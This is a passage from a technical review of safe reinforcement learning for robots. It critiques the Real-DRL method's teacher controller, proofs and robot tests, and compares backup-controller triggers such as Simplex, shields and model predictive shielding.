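N is the batch size, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The other N − n samples come from the self-learning buffer. V(s) is the ellipsoid measure, 0 at the goal and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The setting ρ₂ fixes a minimum share for the teacher's data, and ρ₁ determines how fast that share grows as the state becomes more dangerous. With a batch of five, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, the teacher's buffer supplies no samples at V = 0, three at V = 0.5 and all five at V = 1.

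The published settings are ρ₁ = 10 and ρ₂ = 0.1 for the cart-pole, and ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₂ = 0.05 for the simulated robot. Both use batches of 512. If the cart is at rest with the pole upright, V is the square of its distance from the centre in metres, which gives the following numbers:

| V(s) | Cart's distance from the centre | Teacher's samples, cart-pole | Teacher's samples, simulated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
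| 0 | 0 m | 52 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 m | 103 | 26 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 m | 256 | 26 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 m | 512 | 27 |
| 0.49 | 0.7 m | 512 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 m | 512 | 31 |

On the cart-pole, the student is in control out to 0.7 metres, but under the rule it trains only on the teacher's data from 0.3 metres onwards. For a cart and pole at rest, V is below 0.09 in only about 14 per cent of the self-learning region. In the rest, the student gathers experience that it cannot use until the system is close to its goal again.

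On the simulated robot, the rule barely changes the teacher's share of the batch, which rises from 5 to 6 per cent between the goal and the surface of the ellipsoid. Even in a corner of the safe set, where the robot reaches all four limits at once and V is 4, only 47 of the 512 samples come from the teacher. Mao and colleagues' statement that the whole batch comes from the teaching buffer at V = 1 is false for their robot settings.

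A nearly constant share can still be useful when takeovers are rare. At an intervention rate of 1 per cent, 26 teacher samples are about five times as many as uniform sampling would supply. Early in training, however, the rule can reduce the teacher's share. If the teacher has controlled 30 per cent of the recorded steps, uniform sampling would supply about 154 teacher samples, so the rule cuts the share by more than four-fifths. Since the rule keeps this share nearly constant, any benefit on the robot would come mainly from the fixed minimum ρ₂ and hardly at all from the measure of danger.

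The pseudocode also has no instruction for the start of training, when the teaching buffer is empty but the rule already requires samples from it. Programmers who reuse the method have to decide what to do until the first takeover.

### Tests on the cart-pole

Mao and colleagues tested what each part contributes through *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and compare the results. They used the simulated cart-pole and added random disturbances to friction and to the student's commands. The disturbances stayed within fixed bounds, but the shape of their distribution changed at random from step to step. The student was a plain network without Phy-DRL's fixed controller. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

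The first study compared a student that had two buffers, each with room for 100,000 steps, with a student that trained without the teacher's data and had a single buffer for 200,000 steps of its own experience. Their total capacity was equal, so a difference in memory size can't explain the results. The larger buffer would not have filled anyway, because 100 episodes produce at most 100,000 steps. Mao and colleagues describe the second system as Real-DRL without teaching-to-learn, so the teacher presumably still rescued the cart but no longer supplied training data. If so, the study separates the value of the data from the value of the rescues, which the test of the continual learning machine could not do.

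The student with the teacher's data learned faster and more steadily and reached a higher reward, averaged over five random starting states. The score was the total reward in an episode divided by the time the student was in control. This makes it harder to interpret, because two students with the same total reward get different scores if the teacher stepped in more often for one of them. The comparison also removed the sampling rule along with the teacher's data, since the rule mixes data from two buffers and the student without the teacher's data had only one.

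A second study tested the sampling rule on its own. The researchers compared a student that used two buffers and the sampling rule with one that stored its own and the teacher's data in a single buffer, without the rule. In their environment, 90 per cent of cases resembled the conditions of earlier training and 10 per cent differed greatly from them. After both students had stopped improving, the researchers switched the teacher off and tested both students only in the rare condition, from five random starting states inside the self-learning region.

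The student trained with the rule was clearly safer there, according to plots of its movements. The rule responds to the cart's distance from its goal, not to the rare condition itself, so it can help only if the condition pushes the cart off course. The study also did not include a third student that draws a fixed share of every batch, such as half, from the teacher. The result therefore shows that more of the teacher's data can help in a rare condition, but not that the share has to vary with V. This question matters more for the robot, where the share barely changes.

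In the third study, Mao and colleagues examined the order in which the student learned. They switched off the teacher in episodes 5 and 50 and ran the student alone from five random starting states. By episode 5, after about 80 seconds of practice, the student kept the cart and pole within the safety limits. By episode 50, after about 16 minutes, it also brought them much closer to the goal. The intervention rate over 100 episodes is consistent with these results, since the teacher rarely took over after episode 50. Mao and colleagues call this pattern *automatic hierarchy learning*, in which the student first learns safety from the teacher and then performance from its own experience.

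The runs without the teacher are good evidence that the student had learned to stay safe by itself, at least from those starting states. A low intervention rate alone would not show why the student improved, since it could have learned to stay near the goal from its own steps. The evidence for two separate stages is weaker, because the cart-pole's goal lies at the centre of the safe set and the student earns reward for moving towards it. A student that steadily improves at this one task will first stay within the limits and later settle close to the goal, even if it never learns safety and performance separately.

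The car approaching the wall would be a harder test than the cart-pole, because its reward is highest when it stops near the edge of its safe set. A student that trains heavily on the teacher's early braking might become safe but remain too cautious, and the cart-pole cannot show this. The cart-pole is also easy to rescue, because it has four state variables and one force, and the teacher's model includes its equations of motion apart from the added friction and disturbances. A walking robot can fall in many more ways, and its teacher relies on a rougher model of how the feet meet the ground.

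## The physics-based teacher, its proof and its robot tests

Real-DRL's teacher is a program that uses the machine's equations of motion to compute a new controller at every takeover. It contains no neural network and does not learn. Mao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this controller keeps the machine in the safe set and returns it to the self-learning region.

### From a measurement to a controller

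Equations of motion are usually nonlinear, which makes it hard to prove anything about a controller. The teacher's program writes them as a matrix multiplied by the state, with entries that depend on the state, and then fixes those entries at their values when the takeover begins. The resulting model has the same simple form as the one in Phy-DRL, As + Ba, but the matrices A and B are recomputed at each takeover.

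In the cart-pole's equations, for instance, gravity tips the pole over with an acceleration equal to the pole's angle times a factor that varies with that angle. With the published masses and lengths, this factor is about 23 per second squared at 0.7 radians and about 27 at 0.21 radians. A teacher that takes over at 0.7 radians uses 23 throughout, so it underestimates gravity's effect as the pole comes upright.

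The robots' model treats the body as a single rigid block with forces acting at the feet. Its state has ten numbers: height, three angles, three speeds and three rates of rotation. The only entries in the model that depend on the state convert rates of rotation into changes in the angles, so an update accounts for the way the body is facing and leaning. The model has no terms for ice, loose stones or a load on the robot's back, so these affect the teacher only by changing the measured state.

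The factor χ, which sets the teacher's target, multiplies speeds as well as positions. With χ = 0.3, if the cart crosses the boundary at 0.7 metres, moving at 1 m/s, the target is a position of 0.21 metres and a speed of 0.3 m/s.

The *patch* is the set of states around this target for which the new controller has to work. It extends to either side of the target by a fixed fraction of each safety limit. Mao and colleagues call this fraction θ, but this report calls it β because θ is also the pole's angle. On the cart-pole, β is 0.5 and the position limit is 1 metre, so the patch runs from −0.29 to 0.71 metres.

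If e is the error, meaning the difference between the state and the target, the controller is

a = Fe

where F is a matrix of fixed numbers, the *gain*. The error then changes according to

e′ = (A + BF)e + h

where h is the *model mismatch*, everything that the frozen model gets wrong in one step.

The program has to find an F that shrinks the error. Suppose the state were a single number whose error grows by 20 per cent a step if nothing acts on it, so the next error is 1.2e + a. With F = −0.5 the next error is 0.7e, and its square falls to 49 per cent of its previous value. With several state variables, the program also needs a way to combine their errors into one number. It uses

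W = eᵀPe

and searches for P and F together. The states with W < 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. Four requirements apply:

- The ellipsoid must lie inside the patch.
- The state at takeover must lie inside the ellipsoid.
- Inside the ellipsoid, the controller must never ask for more force than the machine can deliver.
- If the model were exact, each step would have to reduce W to less than α times its old value, where α is a number below 1 chosen in advance. (The exact requirement is slightly stricter, to leave room for mismatch.)

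The search is hard because P and F multiply each other in these requirements. The program avoids this by solving for Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ, and then computing F = RQ⁻¹. In terms of Q and R, each requirement becomes one or more *linear matrix inequalities*. Each inequality requires a matrix M to be positive definite, which means that vᵀMv is above zero for every nonzero vector v. The unknowns can be added together in the entries of M but not multiplied by each other. Standard software solves these problems efficiently. One of the solvers in Mao and colleagues' pseudocode is MATLAB's feasp, which MathWorks' *LMI Solvers* lists for the *feasibility problem* of finding any values that satisfy all the inequalities, not necessarily the best ones.

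### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 5.2, applies if the mismatch stays below a bound, the matrix inequalities have a solution and the settings meet two numerical conditions. In that case, the machine stays in the safe set throughout the takeover, the teacher's actions stay within the machine's limits, and the state returns to the self-learning region after a finite number of steps.

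The proof follows W from one step to the next. The new error is the sum of what the controller leaves over and what the mismatch adds. For any two numbers x and y and any positive φ,

(x + y)² ≤ (1 + φ)x² + (1 + 1/φ)y²

and the same holds for W. The matrix inequalities ensure that the controller's part, including the factor 1 + φ, is less than αW. If the mismatch, measured as hᵀPh, is never larger than κ, it follows that

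W′ < αW + (1 + 1/φ)κ

So W shrinks by the factor α at each step, apart from a constant that the mismatch may add back.

The cart-pole settings are α = 0.9, κ = 0.0008 and φ = 0.01, which make the constant 0.081. If W starts at 1, the largest value the theorem allows, it is below 0.981 after one step, 0.964 after two and 0.948 after three. In the long run it cannot stay above 0.808. Since W never exceeds 1, the cart stays inside the ellipsoid, which lies inside the patch and therefore inside the safe set.

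The cart's target is 0.21 metres from the centre, so the cart is back in the self-learning region if it is within 0.49 metres of the target. The ellipsoid reaches at most 0.5 metres from the target, so it fits within that distance when shrunk by a factor of 0.49/0.5 = 0.98. Because W is a squared measure, the corresponding level is 0.98², or 0.960. The bound on W falls below that level at the third step, so the student should be back in control within 0.06 seconds.

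The two numerical conditions make these steps work for other settings:

η < β + χη < 1

(1 + φ)κ / (φ(1 − α)) < (1 − χ)²η² / β²

The first condition requires the takeover state to lie inside the patch (left half) and the patch to lie inside the safe set (right half). The second condition requires the long-run bound on W (left side) to be below the level at which the machine is certain to be back in the self-learning region.

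Choosing φ = 0.01 makes the long-run bound much looser than necessary. It multiplies κ by 101, whereas φ = 0.1 would multiply it by only 11 and lower the bound from 0.808 to 0.088. However, the larger φ would require the controller to reduce W to 82 per cent of its old value at each step, instead of 89 per cent, before counting the mismatch.

The theorem does not guarantee that the matrix inequalities have a solution. In the lane-keeping example with η = 0.7, a car at the worst corner of the self-learning region leaves its lane on a slippery road whatever the controller does, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail there. The pseudocode does not specify what to do if the solver finds no solution during a takeover. An engineer could look for such cases in advance by running the solver on many states along the boundary, then reduce η until all of them have a solution.

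### When the model is wrong

The guarantee depends on Assumption 5.1, which bounds the mismatch. Mao and colleagues write that they chose κ to satisfy the assumption, using 0.0008 for the cart-pole and 0.01 for the real robot. A smaller κ makes the second numerical condition easier to meet but the assumption harder to meet, because changing κ doesn't make the model more accurate. The matrix P that weighs the mismatch also differs at each takeover, so measuring the mismatch at one takeover doesn't show whether the bound holds at the next.

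For the cart's position, the bound allows at most 1.4 centimetres of unexplained movement per step. The target itself uses some of this allowance, because a cart moving at 0.3 m/s cannot stay at 0.21 metres. It drifts 6 millimetres in each 20-millisecond step, and the equations count this drift as mismatch even if the model is perfect. The paper lists cart speeds of up to 3 m/s, and if the cart crosses the boundary at 2.5 m/s, the target speed is 0.75 m/s and the drift is 1.5 centimetres, which alone exceeds the bound.

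Mao and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail in conditions such as a snow squall, and their Appendix F adds a correction for that case. At each step, the program calculates the mismatch as the difference between the measured state and the state its model predicted. If the mismatch exceeds κ, the program looks for an extra action whose effect in the model matches that difference, and adds it to the teacher's action.

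This correction is approximate because it uses the last step's mismatch to predict the next, which suits a steady slope or a constant load better than a kick that ends before the correction begins. It also cannot correct every part of the state, because the cart-pole has four state variables and only one force. The theorem limits the teacher's original action but not the corrected one, so the corrected action may exceed what the motors can deliver. Mao and colleagues say that the correction restores the assumption, but they do not prove that the machine stays safe while the correction is in use.

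The published formula also appears to have the wrong sign. Suppose the cart moves outwards 0.04 m/s faster than predicted. The extra force should slow it by that amount, but the printed formula gives a force that would speed it up by 0.04 m/s, roughly doubling the mismatch instead of cancelling it. An equation later in the same appendix has a plus where the model requires a minus, so both errors may be in the write-up only and not in the program.

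### Do the published settings meet the conditions?

Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on the cart-pole and on two four-legged robots made by Unitree, a real A1 and a simulated Go2. They state that all three sets of values satisfy the two numerical conditions, but only the cart-pole's do:

| | Cart-pole | Real A1 | Simulated Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η, size of the self-learning region | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
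| β, size of the patch | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| χ, position of the target | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| β + χη, which must lie between η and 1 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Long-run bound on W | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.048 |
| Level that this bound must stay below | 0.960 | 1.96 | 2.89 |
| Both conditions met? | Yes | No | No |

On the A1, the failure means the takeover begins outside the patch. The robot's body may be at most 12 centimetres above or below its intended height, so with η = 0.6 the teacher takes over when the body is 7.2 centimetres off. The target is then 2.2 centimetres from the intended height, and the patch ends 5.8 centimetres from it. The proof covers only errors that start inside the patch, so it does not cover this takeover.

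A misprint may explain this. Another appendix gives the A1's η as 0.3, which meets the first condition but fails the second, since 0.767 is not below 0.49. With that value, the proof would still show that the robot stays in the safe set, but not that it returns to the self-learning region. If the error is in β instead, β values of 0.45 for the A1 and 0.6 for the Go2 would satisfy both conditions.

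The cart-pole satisfies the first condition by only 0.01, which is too small a margin when the state is measured at intervals. The theorem assumes that the teacher takes over exactly on the boundary, but a cart moving at 1 m/s covers 2 centimetres between measurements, so it can be at 0.70 metres in one and at 0.72 in the next. If the teacher takes over at 0.72 metres, the target is 0.216 and the patch ends at 0.716, so the cart is already outside the patch.

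The matrix inequalities also conflict with each other in all three systems. One inequality requires the ellipsoid's half-width in each state variable to exceed √n times that variable's value at takeover, where n is the number of state variables. The cart-pole has four state variables, so if the cart is at 0.7 metres at takeover, the half-width must exceed 1.4 metres. Another inequality requires it to be below 0.5 metres, so no matrix can satisfy both. The gap between the two requirements is even larger for the robots, which have ten state variables.

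For the proof, it is enough that the ellipsoid contains the initial error, which is 0.49 metres for the cart. This condition is weaker than the current inequality and can also be written as a linear matrix inequality. Using it instead removes the conflict between the two requirements on the cart's position, although the full set of requirements might still have no solution.

Mao and colleagues' teachers did control the machines, so their programs must have used settings or inequalities different from the printed ones, or a gain that did not satisfy all the inequalities. The printed pseudocode for the solver doesn't show which, because it pairs the state limits with the action matrix and the action limits with the state matrix. For these machines, the matrices would not have matching sizes. Mao and colleagues have released their code, and comparing it with the conference version of the paper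 should show which values they used. As printed, the theorem does not cover the robots, so the evidence that they were safe comes only from the tests.

### The time it takes to compute a takeover

Both robots receive a new command every 33 milliseconds. At the start of a takeover, the program must also solve the matrix inequalities before the teacher can act. Mao and colleagues wrote a solver for this purpose, ECVXCONE, in the programming language C, and compared it with CVXPY, a general-purpose Python package, on the simulated robot's inequalities:

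| Computer | ECVXCONE | CVXPY |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 13.8 ms | 49.2 ms |
| Mini PC | 33.3 ms | 61.8 ms |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin (a computer for robots) | 35.7 ms | 137.5 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 149.9 ms | 509.4 ms |

ECVXCONE also needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, while CVXPY needs more than 420. ECVXCONE finishes well within one control period on the desktop and barely within it on the mini PC, but it misses the deadline by about 2 milliseconds on the Jetson and takes four and a half periods on the Raspberry Pi. The A1 test used CVXPY on a desktop. CVXPY took 49 milliseconds on a fast desktop in the timing test, so the calculation in the A1 test may well have lasted longer than a control period. Mao and colleagues call solving times of 10 to 40 milliseconds negligible, but 40 milliseconds is longer than the robots' control period.

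The theorem does not account for this delay. While the solver runs, the machine presumably continues under the student's last command, so the teaching region has to be wide enough for this movement. If the A1's legs gave way at the moment of takeover, its body would fall 1.2 centimetres in 49 milliseconds and 11 centimetres in 150. With η = 0.6, the teacher takes over only 4.8 centimetres before the safety limit. A Raspberry Pi would therefore deliver its controller too late, while the desktop would leave 3.6 centimetres for sensor, communication and motor delays and for the teacher to stop the fall.

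Mao and colleagues suggest that a future trigger should warn of danger in advance. The program could then start the calculation before the machine reaches the boundary, and the self-learning region would not have to be made smaller.

### Tests on a real robot

The A1 test started from a student that Mao and colleagues had trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s. They then told it to walk at 0.35 m/s on a real indoor floor, with its body 24 centimetres above the ground. The safe set allowed errors of up to 0.6 m/s in forward speed and 12 centimetres in height, so a robot that stood still or walked slowly backwards would have counted as safe. The set did not limit how far the body could lean.

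The researchers compared three systems: a Phy-DRL policy taken straight from the simulator, the same policy with further learning on the robot but no teacher, and Real-DRL. The simulator training had used random delays and random friction to prepare the policy for the real floor, but both Phy-DRL systems still left the safe set, and Mao and colleagues label them unsafe on their conference poster. Real-DRL stayed inside the set. The second system also learned on the real floor, so practice there was not enough by itself to keep the robot safe. As in the test of the continual learning machine, the comparison does not show how much of the safety came from the teacher's rescues and how much from its data.

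The researchers switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 to see what the student had learned. Each episode lasted 15 seconds. According to Mao and colleagues, the student had learned to walk safely on its own by episode 20, after at most five minutes of practice. They support this with a video of the two episodes. The result is encouraging, but one good 15-second episode is weak evidence of how often the student would fall in an hour of walking. The student also began with a policy from the simulator, so it spent those five minutes adapting to the real floor. Learning to walk from nothing would take longer.

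In a further test the robot had to cope with disturbances that were absent from its earlier training. Mao and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- random changes to the student's commands, with a load of about 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) dropped suddenly on the robot's back
- the same random changes, with a kick from a person and a fault in which the robot's computer or its communications stalled
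- the same random changes, with a sudden push from the side

The robot stayed safe in the video of all three. The stall is especially demanding because it can delay the teacher as well as the student, and the theorem assumes that the teacher always acts on time.

Mao and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each A1 test or how hard the kicks and pushes were. If they tried each combination once, three successes in three attempts would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Their statement that Real-DRL "can always guarantee the safety of the real robot" is much stronger than such a result would support.

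### Tests on simulated rough ground

The Go2 test took place in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator. The robot had to pass four waypoints on ground that began flat and became uneven, with loose stones, trees, large rocks and patches of ice. A navigation program turned the robot's sensor data into a map and planned a route, and the student learned from scratch to follow the planned movements quickly and with little energy. After 4,500 episodes, the researchers compared Real-DRL with its own teacher acting alone and with four rival methods:

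| Method | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 0 | fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | finished | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | 4 | finished | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

Real-DRL finished 18 per cent sooner than the teacher alone and used 19 per cent less energy. Its average power was less than 1 per cent lower, so nearly all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. The faster finish is good evidence that the student added something the teacher lacked, although the teacher is easy to beat on speed because it was designed only for safety.

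The evidence that the student became safe is weaker. The teacher alone also finished without a fall or a collision, so it could have provided all of Real-DRL's safety. Mao and colleagues do not report how often the teacher intervened in this run or how the trained student performs on this ground with the teacher switched off.

The safe set also leaves out some of the dangers in the test. It limits how far the robot's forward speed, height and two of its angles may differ from the planned values, but it does not limit the distance to obstacles. Even a teacher that met every condition of the theorem would therefore depend on the navigation program to avoid a tree. The height may differ from the plan by up to 60 centimetres, which is more than the height of a standing Go2. A robot lying flat would therefore stay within the height limit, and a fall could break only the limits on angle and speed.

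The four competing methods differ from Real-DRL in more than one way. CLF-DRL, whose reward is built on a Lyapunov function, and Phy-DRL have no backup controller. Runtime assurance and neural Simplex have one that relies on a fixed physical model, while Real-DRL's teacher updates its model at each takeover. A fixed model of the robot's rotation becomes inaccurate whenever the body turns or leans away from the position an engineer computed it for.

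Mao and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by running their own teacher with a fixed model and with an updated one on ground covered with random stones. The teacher failed to keep the robot safe with the fixed model. With the updated model it kept the robot safe and also withstood sudden kicks. This suggests that the two rival methods with backup controllers may have failed because of their models, whether or not their students learned from takeovers. A comparison that gave every method the same updating teacher would separate the two explanations.

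The table lists one outcome for each method and doesn't give the number of runs or a measure of spread. A robot that fell under one method might have finished on another attempt, and the ten-second advantage over the teacher could be larger or smaller on a different course.

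## When a backup controller should take over

Real-DRL's trigger depends only on the machine's state. If the car leaves the self-learning region, the teacher takes over even if the student is already braking as hard as it can. Other triggers also depend on the action the student proposes.

Every trigger can make two kinds of error. In a *late takeover*, the backup controller gets control in a state that is no longer recoverable. In a *needless takeover*, it gets control even though the student's action would have kept the machine recoverable. Designers have good reason to make the teacher intervene early, because one late takeover can wreck the car, while a needless one only briefly interrupts the student's practice. But if the teacher always intervenes early, the student never learns what it can do close to the limit. How often a trigger makes each error depends largely on what its designer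 can supply: a formula for the recoverable states, a model of the machine, records of accidents, or a human supervisor's time.

### A boundary worked out in advance

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a simple, safe one. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design a new switching rule for the monitor in each system.

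*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the design to a student that learns. It calls an action *unrecoverable* if, within one time step, the action would take the machine to a state from which the backup controller cannot guarantee safety. The monitor can check this by simulating one step, or by computing every state the machine could reach in one step. Another method ignores the student's action. The designer shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the machine can move in one step, and the backup takes over anywhere outside the smaller set. This method is simple, but the backup takes over needlessly when the student is already turning back.

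One of their tests used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among fixed obstacles. The backup begins by braking at 1.6 m/s², so from speed v the rover needs v²/3.2 metres to stop. It also has to stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle, and the designers added 1 centimetre for blind spots between the sensors. Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates the student's next action, and the backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would then be closer than

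0.2 + v²/3.2 + 0.01 metres

At the top speed of 0.8 m/s this is 41 centimetres, and at half that speed it is 26.

In the original Simplex design, the high-performance controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. In Phan and colleagues' design, it regains control automatically once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. That distance includes a 40-centimetre margin, which is how far the rover travels in five steps at top speed. The margin keeps the two controllers from alternating at every step.

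The student had already trained for 5 million steps. The backup took over in 456 of the next 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds per affected run. Braking takes at most half a second, so the backup spent most of this time turning the rover to a random safe heading and driving until it had enough space. The student kept training during the takeovers. When later tested on its own, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

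Another test, on a simulated artificial pancreas, shows why the trigger must depend on more than the current state. The controller gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, whose blood glucose must not fall below 4 mmol/L. The backup can only switch the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already in the body. The monitor therefore simulates what would happen if the pump delivered the proposed dose and then stopped, since waiting for low glucose would always be too late. With a deliberately under-trained student, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

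One line of algebra gives the rover's boundary because the obstacles don't move and the backup controller avoids them mainly by braking. If a machine moves in more complicated ways, or its safety rule covers more than distance, the designer needs another way to find the boundary.

### Shields built from a formal rule

Some safety rules concern sequences of events. For example, a valve may have to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens, and no single reading of the valve shows whether the controller is obeying this rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold now, at the next step or always. A program then uses the rule to compute a *shield*, a trigger that blocks any action that could lead to a violation.

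The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Within these rules, the student has to learn to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible.

The program turns the rules and a rough model of the tank into a game between two players. One player, the tank, chooses any next water level that the model permits, and the other chooses the valve setting. The program first crosses out every state that breaks a rule. It then crosses out every state from which the tank can force the game into a crossed-out state, whatever the valve setting, and repeats this step until there are no more states to cross out. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game within the remaining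 states.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. The shield does not let the student open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain during the three seconds a closed valve must stay closed.

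A *preemptive* shield gives the student a list of the safe actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield replaces the student's choice only if that choice is unsafe, so it also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list as input. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the student rank several actions and had the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the takeover closer to the student's ranking. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The only student to find the best route ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

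A shield provably blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could then lead to a violation. The remaining needless takeovers happen because the model permits behaviour that never occurs in reality. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield still forbids it. A model that leaves out something dangerous causes late takeovers. If a burst fitting lets in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow, and the proof does not cover this case.

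Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car learning to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The student without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface. The shield prevented all violations and left the student's performance unchanged.

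Adding the shield only after training also works, but less well. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares this with shielding during training on several simulated tasks, including cruise control and an oil pump. Students that trained with the shield performed better, because a student that trains without it may settle on an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting.

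The game has to cover every situation in advance, so a shield for a car in a car park would need to account for every possible arrangement of the other cars.

### Simulating the rescue before it is necessary

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids this by checking only the state the machine is about to enter. At each step, *model predictive shielding* works as follows:

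1. The student proposes an action, and a simulator computes the state it would lead to.
2. From that state, the simulator runs the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine reaches a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, such as standing still, and breaks no limit on the way, the real machine executes the student's action. Otherwise it executes the backup's.

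Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the program runs this check every half second. The student wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². After half a second, the car would have covered 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres, so it would be 34.75 metres from the wall and moving at 21 m/s. With braking of 5 m/s², stopping from that speed takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres. The simulated rescue fails, so the teacher brakes now, while the car can still stop in 40 metres.

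If the student had proposed full braking in the same state, it would have kept control, because after half a second the car would be 35.6 metres from the wall at 17.5 m/s and would need 30.6 metres to stop. The student regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes the check. For example, once the teacher has slowed the car to 7.5 m/s, 10.6 metres from the wall, the student may coast for half a second.

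The proof of safety assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the student's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable too. If it fails, the backup acts instead, and by definition its action in a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. The proof assumes nothing about the student, which can be an untrained neural network. The time each check takes grows only linearly with N. If the computer runs out of time, it can treat the student's action as unsafe, which may cause an unnecessary takeover but never a late one.

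Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart-pole. The student had learned to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the student was always safe even without the shield, and the shield reduced the distance the cart covered. In runs of 1,000 steps, the student alone was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded system always was. A version whose backup could only hold the cart and pole near rest was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved. As with the gas turbine, a weaker backup made the trigger reject more of the student's actions.

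Strictly, the proof does not cover this test, because Bastani used an approximation of the cart-pole's equations to work out where the backup is safe. The method requires a machine whose next state depends only on its present state and action, an exact model of how it moves, and accurate sensors. If the model is built for a dry road but the road is icy, a car coasting at 20 m/s will be about 40 metres from the wall when the backup takes over, which is far too late.

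Two recent papers combine such shields with models learned from data. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one to Dyna-Q, a method in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings and also practises inside it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a type of model that predicts the machine's next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A shield can use this estimate to leave a wider margin where data is scarce, but the backup controller will then take over needlessly more often there.

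### Recoveries that also serve the task

Even with an exact model, model predictive shielding can get in the student's way. If a parked van blocks the road, a backup controller that can only brake will stop the car behind it. When the student tries to drive on, the backup stops it again, although the car could have steered around the van. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss *recovery regret*. In a state s where the backup takes over, the loss is

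V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b)

where V\*(s) is the best return possible from s, and Q\*(s, b) is the return if the machine executes the backup's action b and acts perfectly from then on. Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the system visits, counting zero wherever the student keeps control.

Their method, *dynamic model predictive shielding*, keeps Bastani's check but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches for a sequence of n actions that maximises

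r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The ordinary backup must be able to rescue the machine from every state in the plan. The machine executes only the first action of the plan, then repeats the procedure. If the planner finds no such plan, the ordinary backup acts.

The last term in the sum is the student's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side for the same reward, but a puddle lies further along on the right, beyond the planner's horizon. The student's estimate includes the penalty for the puddle, so the planner sends the robot left. The student also learns from the planner's actions, and its better estimates improve later plans.

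Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the planner could sample without limit, a bound on the recovery regret would shrink in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned ahead. With γ = 0.9, planning ten more steps would reduce the bound by about two-thirds. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with n, so they used n = 5.

They compared the two methods on 13 simulated tasks. In the five with fixed surroundings, neither method needed any takeovers in the reported results. In the other eight, a vehicle had to get past moving obstacles or through openings in rotating walls around its goal. The table gives takeovers per episode and the final return, averaged over five training runs:

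| Vehicle and task | Takeovers, ordinary | Takeovers, dynamic | Return, ordinary | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates in any direction: moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| one wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| two walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| two thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Steers with two wheels: moving obstacles | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
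| one wall | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
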